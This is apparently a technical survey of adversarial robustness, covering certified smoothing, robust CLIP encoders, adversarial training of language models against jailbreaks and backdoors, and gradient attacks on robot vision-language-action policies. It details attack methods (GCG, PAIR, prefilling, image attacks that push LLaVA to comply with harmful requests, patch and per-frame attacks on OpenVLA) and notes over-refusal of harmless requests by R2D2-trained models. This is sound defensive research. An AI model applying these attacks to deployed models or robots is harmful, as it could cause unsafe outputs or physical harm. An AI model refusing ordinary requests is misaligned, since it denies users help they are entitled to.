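The two linear classifiers from the discussion of the min-max problem show why protection against one norm can be weak against another. Classifier A relies on 100 weak inputs (weight 0.1 each, margin 2) and classifier B on one strong input (weight 3, margin 1.5). A new classifier, C, adds their scores together. The smallest change that brings each one to its decision boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞, by ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2, and by the largest weight for a change to a single input:

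| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | One input only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.27 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes of 0.25 favours B over A, although B is the weakest of the three against an attacker who concentrates the change on one input. A patch attack also concentrates the change, but on a larger scale. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but can change each value inside it by up to the full range, about 32 times the limit of 8/255.

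To train against two norms at once, a researcher can run PGD separately in each ball and update the weights on whichever altered image has the higher loss. A milder alternative is to average the two losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* addresses this problem. With seven steps per attack, training takes about 15 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with eight times for a single norm. Protecting against several norms can also weaken the protection against each. Classifier C withstands an ℓ∞ change of 0.25 and an ℓ2 change of 1, and neither A nor B withstands both, but C's ℓ∞ limit is about half of B's.

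Even a network trained on several norms has no particular protection against changes that fall outside the limits of all of them, such as shifting an image by one pixel or the rotation that helped Tramèr and colleagues evade the Mądry MNIST network. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes to train against depends on the application.

### Certified robustness through randomized smoothing

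For a given classifier, norm and budget, PGD and AutoAttack give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no allowed change can alter the answer.

Randomized smoothing gives such proofs for networks that are too large for exact verification. The smoothed classifier runs an ordinary classifier f on many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the class that f chooses most often. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a class that f chooses by a large majority will remain the most common choice.

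Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for ℓ2 changes. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every ℓ2 change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, for which R is exactly the distance from the image to the boundary. No other classifier with the same two probabilities can have an adversarial example closer than that.

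Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. If f assigns the same class to 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence. Using 0.87 and 0.13 in the formula reduces R to 0.56. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, and certifying one image can require thousands of passes through the network.

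More noise increases R for a given p_A, but it also obscures the image and makes the classifier f less accurate, so a larger σ doesn't always help. Adversarial training can improve f. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes earlier work that combined adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing and achieved the best ℓ2 certificates of its time.

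Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness only within an ℓ2 ball, which guarantees little against the ℓ∞ changes used in most tests. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers all ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, so with σ = 0.5 the network would have to assign the same class to about 99.97% of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius covers all ℓ∞ changes of up to only about a third of 1/255.

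*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The ℓ1 radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values. The new method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. The certificates therefore depend on how accurate that approximation is.

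The 76.1% certified accuracy and the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached under AutoAttack at 8/255 are for different attack budgets, so the higher figure doesn't show that certified accuracy has caught up with empirical accuracy. An ℓ1 budget of 3 lets an attacker change three colour values by their full range, or all 3,072 by about a quarter of a step each, where a step is 1/255 of the range. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

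## Adversarial training of vision-language encoders and language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. An image encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that other models use as a description of the image, and a language model outputs text. Adversarial training of either is still a min-max problem, but it needs a new loss and, for text, a new set of allowed changes.

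### Losses for embeddings and text

CLIP consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and a matching text have embeddings pointing in similar directions. To classify an image, a researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on those classes. The cosine similarities act as class scores, so PGD works as it does on any classifier.

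Models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass CLIP's image embeddings to a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for an answer of T tokens y₁, …, y_T is

L = −Σ ln P(y_t | earlier tokens, image, question)

An untargeted attack changes the image to raise this loss for a correct answer, while a targeted attack changes it to lower the loss for text the attacker chose. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* treats such a model as a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so an attack can produce outputs the application's designers never considered.

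A caption can also be partly right, so researchers often replace accuracy with a score called CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. CIDEr scores can exceed 100.

Mao and Yang (2023) call CLIP a single point of failure in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* because many models use it as their encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered images by up to 4/255 to fool LLaVA, then gave them to OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model. OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score fell from 79.7 on clean images to 8.3 on the altered ones.

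### TeCoA

Text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) comes from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on PGD images and leaves the text encoder fixed. If s_k(z) is the cosine similarity between the embedding of image z and the text for class k, the loss for an image x with label y is

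L_TeCoA = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −ln(e^(s_y(z)) / Σₖ e^(s_k(z)))

TeCoA uses the Mądry loss with the cosines between image and text embeddings as the class scores. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image and text embeddings. TeCoA keeps the text embeddings in the loss to preserve that match.

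Mao and colleagues trained for 10 epochs with 2-step PGD at ε = 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10 steps and 2 epochs at the same ε, which raised robust accuracy on ImageNet, the training dataset, from 35.8% to 53.2%. Average robust accuracy on 13 other datasets stayed at 38.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted Schlarmann and colleagues' settings for its own comparisons.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the texts for the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also doesn't depend on the length of the image embedding. Suppose the original encoder gives an image the embedding (3, 4) and the correct text has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 1. If fine-tuning changes the image's embedding to (30, 40), the cosine similarity is still 1 and the TeCoA loss doesn't change.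 But LLaVA's language model was trained on embeddings of the original length, and its input is now ten times as large.

### FARE

Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and trains φ to give every altered image nearly the same embedding that φ_org gives the clean one:

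L_FARE = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂²

In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (30, 40) gives a loss of 27² + 36² = 2,025 even without an attack. The clean image is one of the allowed choices of z, so a small FARE loss guarantees that the clean image's new embedding is close to its original one. As with TRADES, PGD needs a random start because φ and φ_org are identical when training begins.

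Schlarmann and colleagues proved that keeping embeddings close to the originals also preserves zero-shot classification. If fine-tuning moves an embedding of length ℓ by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text embedding changes by at most 2d/ℓ. For example, moving an embedding of length 30 by 3 changes every cosine similarity by at most 0.2. The bound also holds for classes that never appeared in training.

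They trained TeCoA and FARE encoders at ε = 2/255 and ε = 4/255, with 10 PGD steps of 1/255. Training for two epochs on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over 13 datasets, LLaVA's CIDEr score on the COCO captioning dataset, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. The attacks use ε = 4/255.

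| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
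| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA kept 89% of its original caption score with FARE and 76% with TeCoA, while their results under attack were much closer. TeCoA was better on ImageNet, with 44.3% robust accuracy to FARE's 33.3%, because it was trained on the ImageNet labels. Both methods made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't in the image. On a test of such errors, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

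The robust encoders did best against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, and none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. This is compatible with the large drops in the table, because forcing an exact sentence is much harder than spoiling a caption.

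The results also depend on the strength of the attack. The targeted attack ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps, it succeeded 59.3% of the time against the original encoder at 2/255. In a separate test of OpenFlamingo with the 4/255 FARE encoder, an older attack at 4/255 reduced the caption score to 55.6. The newer combination of attacks reduced it to 21.7 and ran about eight times as fast.

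Researchers have since looked for better ways to preserve what CLIP learned. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) criticises adversarial fine-tuning for departing from both the data and the objective of CLIP's original training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several alternatives. PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions, whereas FARE matches its embeddings. AdvFLYP matches both and trains on captioned images from the web. The method proposed in the same paper limits how far an image's embedding may move, depending on how the original text encoder responds near that image.

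### Why PGD can't be applied directly to text

Text tokens are discrete, so PGD can't change "dog" by a small amount the way it can change a pixel value by 1/255. PGD can compute a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, but a step along that gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token. Rounding to the nearest token may restore the original word.

The attacker can search over whole tokens instead, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common attack of this kind, uses gradients to pick candidate token replacements and then tests many of them. R2D2, an adversarial training method based on GCG, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one adversarial example.

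### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by letting the training attack use embeddings that don't match any real token. The attack changes a prompt's token embeddings from e₁, …, eₙ to e₁ + δ₁, …, eₙ + δₙ, where each δᵢ has an ℓ2 length of at most ε. They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. Ten gradient steps take 20 passes, and R2D2 took at least 299 times as much computation for training as a whole.

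The training data pairs each harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack is targeted, so it looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then updates the weights to reduce

−ln P(y | x + δ) + ln P(ŷ | x + δ) − ln P(y′ | x′)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model to give a helpful answer y′ to an ordinary request x′, without an attack, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by refusing everything. The second term has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost stop rewarding further progress on the first two terms once those terms pass a threshold.

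A second version, CAPO, trains without ordinary conversations. It compares the attacked model with a frozen copy that receives the clean prompt, and measures how much more the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer. Training moves this difference toward a fixed value rather than maximising it, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

Even a low worst-case loss in CAT or CAPO training would not guarantee robustness to real text attacks, because the changes used in training don't include adding tokens to a prompt. Much of the protection nevertheless carried over to text attacks on the models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. No attack in the main tests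 succeeded against a Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO, but each test used only 40 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. PAIR also remained effective against two of the models trained with CAT.

A control experiment showed that the attack mattered, since CAPO training without it gave no extra robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches such a correlation across only four data points, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding attacks, which take less compute, can replace GCG in tests.

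#### The cost in usefulness

All the models trained with CAT lost some accuracy on standard knowledge tests, and a larger ε made them more robust but less useful. These tests can also miss a much bigger loss of usefulness, because they usually omit the chat template (the formatting that marks a user's message), while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a conversation and still score well on the knowledge tests.

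Xhonneux and colleagues found this problem in the R2D2 model. It often refused harmless requests, even one for a story, when they were written as commands, like the harmful requests in its training data. Models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer of these harmless requests.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's hidden activations instead of its input. If the model is g(f(x)), where f turns the prompt x into hidden activations and g turns those into an answer, the attack adds δ to f(x), and training makes the good answer more likely despite the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD to find the δ that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely. The attacks in earlier work on LAT only made the good answer less likely.

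They perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at prompt positions. They reason that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and that activations represent more abstract concepts than the input does. Attacking the activations might therefore bring out the suppressed behaviour directly, so that training can act on it.

The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training, after ordinary refusal training, and after refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations. The first two rows measure usefulness, and the others give attack success rates. In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

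| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The method in the last column took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and on Llama 2, R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much. The Llama 3 results don't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks. The automatic grader counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower. But Sheshadri and colleagues still found manual attacks that produced harmful answers.

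LAT also helped to remove backdoors, which make a model behave harmfully when a secret keyword appears. In one of five such models, ordinary preference training raised a safety score, measured with the keyword present, from −12.9 to −8.7. Adding LAT raised it to 2.7, although the training never used the keyword. LAT was less successful at removing dangerous knowledge from models. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance in models trained with LAT, compared with 74.7% in those trained without it.

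*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the speed of embedding-space PGD as the reason this kind of training is practical. But the defence results above date from 2024 and come from models with fewer than ten billion weights, so they provide little evidence about larger models or newer attacks.

### Models with an image encoder and a language model

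LLaVA contains both a vision encoder and a language model, as do the vision-language-action policies that control robots. A robust encoder protects only the image input. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, together with images optimised to make it comply. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests when it used the original encoder and 15 when it used the FARE encoder. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively. FARE therefore removed most of the attack's effect, but the language model still answered about a third of the requests.

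Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that encoders like FARE can't become much more robust while they have to stay compatible with CLIP. They took encoders adversarially trained on huge collections of captioned images and trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% compared with encoders like FARE.

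Before this resource-intensive step, they chose an encoder by fitting a linear map from each candidate's embeddings to CLIP's and testing zero-shot classification under PGD. Encoders adversarially trained on image-text pairs did well. Those adversarially trained only on ImageNet labels did much worse, so robustness as a classifier isn't enough.

Malik and colleagues also ran PGD through the whole model during training, using the loss on the written answer. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this made LLaVA worse on both clean and attacked images. With a robust encoder, it added 1.9 points to caption scores and 4.3% to question accuracy. The encoder has to be robust first, probably because the later layers can't recover information that the attack has destroyed in the encoder.

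They found that strong random transformations of the image also protect models with an ordinary encoder, and take less computation. The transformations raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in this test knew the model's weights and not the transformations. Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing with EOT, so this defence needs to be tested against EOT before anyone relies on it.

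## How PGD is applied to a robot's vision-language-action policy

Like LLaVA, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy consists mainly of an image encoder and a language model, but it outputs robot movements instead of sentences. PGD can attack it by perturbing the camera image, but the loss has to reflect how far and in which direction the robot moves, since a wrong movement may be too small to matter. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so an attack on individual images has to compute a new perturbation for every frame.

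### How OpenVLA chooses a movement

Many of these attacks target OpenVLA, an open-source policy with about seven billion weights, which its developers trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how the policy turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a written instruction into an action:

1. Two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, each divide the image into 256 square tiles and compute an embedding for every tile. DINOv2 contributes more spatial detail, and SigLIP more information about what the image shows.
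2. OpenVLA joins the two embeddings of each tile, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model, Llama 2, reads the converted tiles and the instruction, then outputs seven tokens, one at a time.
4. Each token stands for one number. Three numbers move the robot's hand along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper.

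Llama 2 can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers divided the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin to one of the 256 least used tokens. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training actions. The range also limits an attacker, who can reverse a movement but can't make the policy output a value outside it.

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned its two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, on robot data because frozen encoders performed poorly. The public versions therefore differ from the ones in OpenVLA, and if an attacker has only the public versions, adversarial examples built on them may not transfer to OpenVLA.

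Other policies output continuous numbers. OpenVLA-OFT replaces Llama 2's output layer with a regression head, a four-layer network that computes the action values directly (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Pi-0 and SmolVLA have flow-matching heads, which start from random numbers and turn them into actions in small steps. At each step, a network uses the current numbers, the image and the instruction to compute how the numbers should change.

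*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) ran PGD on all three kinds of head. The OpenVLA-OFT model in these tests uses two cameras and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs eight actions at a time. SmolVLA uses three cameras and outputs 50 actions at a time.

### One frame under attack

Suppose an attacker can alter each image on its way from the camera to the policy. The attack on a frame x runs as follows:

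1. Run the policy on x and save its action, or its visual features, as a reference.
2. Run PGD on x from a random start, with a loss that grows as the output of the policy, or only of its encoders, moves away from the reference. As with a classifier, each step follows the gradient back to the pixels and projects the result into the ball around x. Call the final image x′.
3. Give x′ to the policy. The robot carries out the resulting action, the camera records a new frame, and the attack returns to line 1.

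Each attacked action moves the arm and so affects the next frame, which means the attacker can't compute all the changes to the frames in advance from a recording of a normal attempt. For the same reason, nobody has a correct action to compare with partway through a rollout (one complete attempt at a task), so the attack uses the policy's own action on the clean frame as the label. If that action would have missed the object, pushing the policy away from it could help the robot succeed.

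PGD also maximises the error in the next action, not the chance that the whole task fails. If 20 attacked frames each shift the hand 1 mm to the left and the policy doesn't correct the shifts, the hand ends up 2 cm off course, but shifts that alternate between left and right cancel out. An attack on recorded frames can therefore measure how much single actions change, but only a rollout can test whether the robot still completes its task.

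### Losses on the action

The most direct loss for OpenVLA is the cross-entropy on its seven action tokens, which has the same form as LLaVA's loss on a written answer. The attacker raises this loss for the tokens the policy chooses on the clean frame. Tai used it with ten signed-gradient steps of size ε/4. The loss does not distinguish between wrong tokens, although each token stands for a bin on a scale of action values. When that scale runs from −1 to 1, each bin is 2/256 wide, so choosing a neighbouring bin is wrong but changes the value by only about 0.008.

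Suppose the clean action value is about 0, and PGD can reach two altered images:

| Image | Probability of the clean bin | Rest of the probability | Token loss | Change in the action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% on the neighbouring bin | 3.91 | 0.008 |
| B | 45% | 55% on the outermost bin | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The token loss ranks A far above B. If the range from −1 to 1 corresponds to 4 cm of movement, A shifts the hand by 0.16 mm and B by 2 cm.

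Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed losses that take the size of the movement into account. For each action value, their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) picks whichever end of the range, v_far, is further from the correct value. It averages the bin values v_b, weighted by their probabilities p_b, and changes the image to minimise

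(Σ p_b v_b − v_far)²

In the example, the weighted average is 0.008 for A and 0.55 for B. With v_far = 1, the loss is 0.98 for A and 0.21 for B, so B scores better under UADA. The attack can also get a usable gradient from the average, but not from the choice of the most probable bin.

The average can also rank an image that leaves the action unchanged above one that changes it. If an image puts 60% of the probability on the clean bin and 40% on the outermost one, the average moves by 0.4, but a policy that picks the most probable bin still outputs the clean action. An image that puts all the probability on a bin 0.3 away from the clean one does change the movement, yet UADA gives it a worse score.

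A second loss from Wang and colleagues, the Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA), uses only the three numbers that move the hand. If a is the correct movement and a′ the attacked one, it minimises

α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖₂

where α and β are weights. The first term turns the movement away from its intended direction and the second increases its distance from the intended movement. A consistent error in direction can build up over many frames even if each one is small.

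The token loss works well for a targeted attack because lowering the cross-entropy for a chosen bin raises the probability of the movement the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues used it to push chosen action values to zero, which suppresses the robot's movement along the corresponding axes.

They also compared UADA with cross-entropy, using adversarial patches on LIBERO, a simulated robot-manipulation benchmark with four suites of tasks. When the attack targeted movement along the x axis, cross-entropy patches shifted that value by 14.1% of the largest possible deviation and UADA patches shifted it by 21.0%, but both kinds made nearly every rollout fail. The choice of loss mattered more when they made the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data and tested them on the LIBERO versions. On the Object suite, the failure rate was 60.8% with cross-entropy and 98.8% with UADA.

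### Losses for continuous actions

With a regression head, the attacker can maximise the squared distance between the attacked and clean actions, ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖₂². The output has no bins to average over, and the loss grows with the size of the change in the action. As with the TRADES loss, the attack needs a random start.

A flow-matching head complicates the comparison between attacked and clean outputs because its output also depends on the random numbers z from which it starts. For example, the policy might output 0.10 and 0.16 on the same clean frame because z differed. If the attacked and clean runs use different z, the loss counts this kind of difference as damage from the attack. The attacker can remove this error by using the same z for both runs.

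The policy draws new random numbers z when the robot acts, so a change to the input that works for one z may fail for the next. Averaging the gradient over several values of z, as in Expectation over Transformation, makes the attack more reliable, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of values. Computing each gradient also requires backpropagating through all the small steps that produce the actions.

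Tai ran SmolVLA with fresh random numbers, as a deployed robot would, and the measured variety of its clean outputs changed only slightly between draws. This is some evidence that sampling noise is a minor problem for that policy, but the measure is an average over 200 frames, so single frames could still differ more.

### Losses on the visual features

An attacker can also ignore the actions and change what the language model receives. ADVLA, a method from Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, compares the projector's output F on the altered and clean frames and maximises

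1 − cos(F(x′), F(x))

This attack also starts from random noise. It requires the weights of the encoders and the projector, but not those of the language model or the action head. Each step takes less compute because OpenVLA's encoders have only about 600 million of the model's seven billion weights.

ADVLA can restrict the perturbation to the tiles that receive the most attention inside an encoder. When limited to the top 10% of tiles, the perturbation mainly covers the robot arm and its surroundings. The ℓ∞ budget still applies to every pixel in those tiles.

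The paper's formulas clip each step to the budget and then add it to the altered image, whereas PGD has to clip the total change from the original image. If the code follows the formulas, six steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at least 6/255, which exceeds the stated budget of 4/255. It is therefore worth checking how the code clips before reusing the method.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack the features in two ways. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on the first of these terms and 0.2 on the second:

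- The **contrastive term** grows when a tile's clean embedding no longer resembles the attacked embedding of the same tile more than it resembles those of other tiles.
- The **alignment term** is the average of |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|, where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the clean and attacked embeddings of tile i and wⱼ is the embedding of word j in the instruction.

If the similarity between a tile showing a pot and the word "pot" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.5 to the average in the alignment term. An increase of 0.5 would contribute the same amount, so the term rewards any change in how the image relates to the instruction.

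Feature losses work with any action head, and Xu and colleagues used the same method on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0. But a large change in the features doesn't guarantee a large change in the action, because the language model may not use the features that changed. A loss based on cosines also misses changes in an embedding's length. A failed feature attack is therefore weak evidence that the policy is robust, since an attack on the action may still succeed.

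### From camera pixels to encoder inputs

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. OpenVLA's standard software blocks this gradient because it converts each frame to an ordinary image object before passing it to the encoders. Tai therefore rebuilt the calculation by hand so that gradients could reach the pixels.

The official LIBERO evaluation renders each frame at 256 by 256 pixels, rotates it by 180 degrees and resizes it to 224 by 224. An attacker who alters the frame before the resizing has to compute the gradient through that step, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken a change designed without taking it into account.

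Number formats can cause errors that are harder to notice. Researchers often run OpenVLA in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 0.5 and 1 are spaced 1/256 apart, or about one pixel level. If the attack stores its image in this format, rounding erases much smaller steps. It is safer to keep the perturbation in 32-bit numbers and convert only the copy that goes into the model. A useful final check is to save the attacked frame as an ordinary 8-bit image, run it through the original software and confirm that the action still changes.

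#### Scaling the budget

The software also rescales the pixel values before they reach the encoders. For SigLIP, it subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.5. For the red channel of DINOv2, it subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229. The subtraction doesn't affect the size of a change, but the division does, so a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes

- 0.031/0.5 = 0.063 for SigLIP
- 0.031/0.229 = 0.137 for DINOv2's red channel.

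An attacker who limits changes to 0.031 (8/255) in the rescaled values, without adjusting for the rescaling, would allow changes to the original image of only 4/255 through SigLIP and 1.8/255 through DINOv2's red channel. The attack would be weaker than its stated budget implies, and the policy would appear more robust than it is.

Even with correct scaling, an attack that treats the two encoders' inputs as separate images can produce a pair of inputs that no single camera image could. For example, it could raise a pixel's red value from 100 to 108 for SigLIP and lower the same value to 92 for DINOv2, with both changes within the budget of 8/255.

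The solution is to change the original image and derive both inputs from it. By the chain rule, the slope for a red pixel value is then

slope = g_SigLIP/0.5 + g_DINOv2/0.229

where the two g's are the slopes with respect to the rescaled values. If g_SigLIP is 3 and g_DINOv2 is −1, the total is 6 − 4.4 = 1.6, so the attack raises the pixel for both encoders. Separate attacks would have moved it in opposite directions.

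Tai used both approaches. In the tests on recorded OpenVLA frames, PGD changed the rescaled values, with a separate ε for each channel. This gives the right size of change but doesn't by itself make the inputs to the two encoders match. In the rollouts, PGD changed the original image and rescaled it for both encoders within the gradient calculation, so every attacked input came from one real image.

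### Several cameras

A policy with two cameras takes in two images, each with its own ℓ∞ ball. An attacker who controls both cameras can run PGD on the two images together, with twice as many pixel values to change. If the attacker controls only one, the policy still receives a clean image from the other camera and correct readings of the robot's own position. A test report should therefore state which cameras the attacker controls.

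Physical attacks are further constrained because one sticker appears in both camera views, at a different place, size and angle in each. The wrist camera's view also changes as the arm moves. Xu and colleagues could not compute in real time how a sticker's appearance in one view corresponds to its appearance in the other, so they placed a separate patch in each camera's image. Their results for OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0 therefore apply to an attacker who can insert a patch into each image, and a single printed sticker might do more or less damage.

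### Computing time and control speed

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, OpenVLA takes about 0.17 seconds to produce an action. Zhang and colleagues report that one ADVLA step takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. Six steps on each frame therefore take about 0.36 seconds, twice as long as the policy takes per action. At five commands per second, there would be time for at most three steps per command, even if the policy took no time.

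A simulator can pause while the attacker computes, so a simulated rollout doesn't show whether the attack could keep up with a real robot. Speed is less of a problem for the attacker when the policy outputs several actions per image. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight, and if it carries out all of them before it uses another image, the attacker has to alter only one frame for every eight actions.

Delay alone can also lower a robot's success rate. OpenVLA's developers found that a version with weights compressed to 8 bits, which ran at only 1.2 actions per second, succeeded in 58.1% of rollouts, compared with 71.3% for the uncompressed model. They attributed the drop to the slower speed, because the compressed model predicted tokens about as accurately on recorded data. A test of per-frame PGD on a real robot would therefore need a control run in which unaltered images arrive equally late.

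### Reusable patches and object textures

An attacker can avoid computing during the rollout by preparing one adversarial patch for all frames. If M is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered frame is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ

Each value in the patch δ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest of the image stays the same. The method is still gradient optimisation with a projection, but the projection only clips δ to that range and does not keep each pixel within ε of its original value. Xu and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 pixels, which cover about 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

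A patch has to work on frames that the attacker hasn't seen, so the optimisation averages the loss over many recorded frames. Wang and colleagues took 50 gradient steps on each batch of frames and rotated and skewed the patch at random, so that it would also work from slightly different camera angles. They kept the patches from covering the robot or the objects, since hiding the target would make the task fail even if the patch had no adversarial effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, one UADA patch for the Spatial suite takes about 15 hours to make on an H100. The attacker then needs no computation during the rollout.

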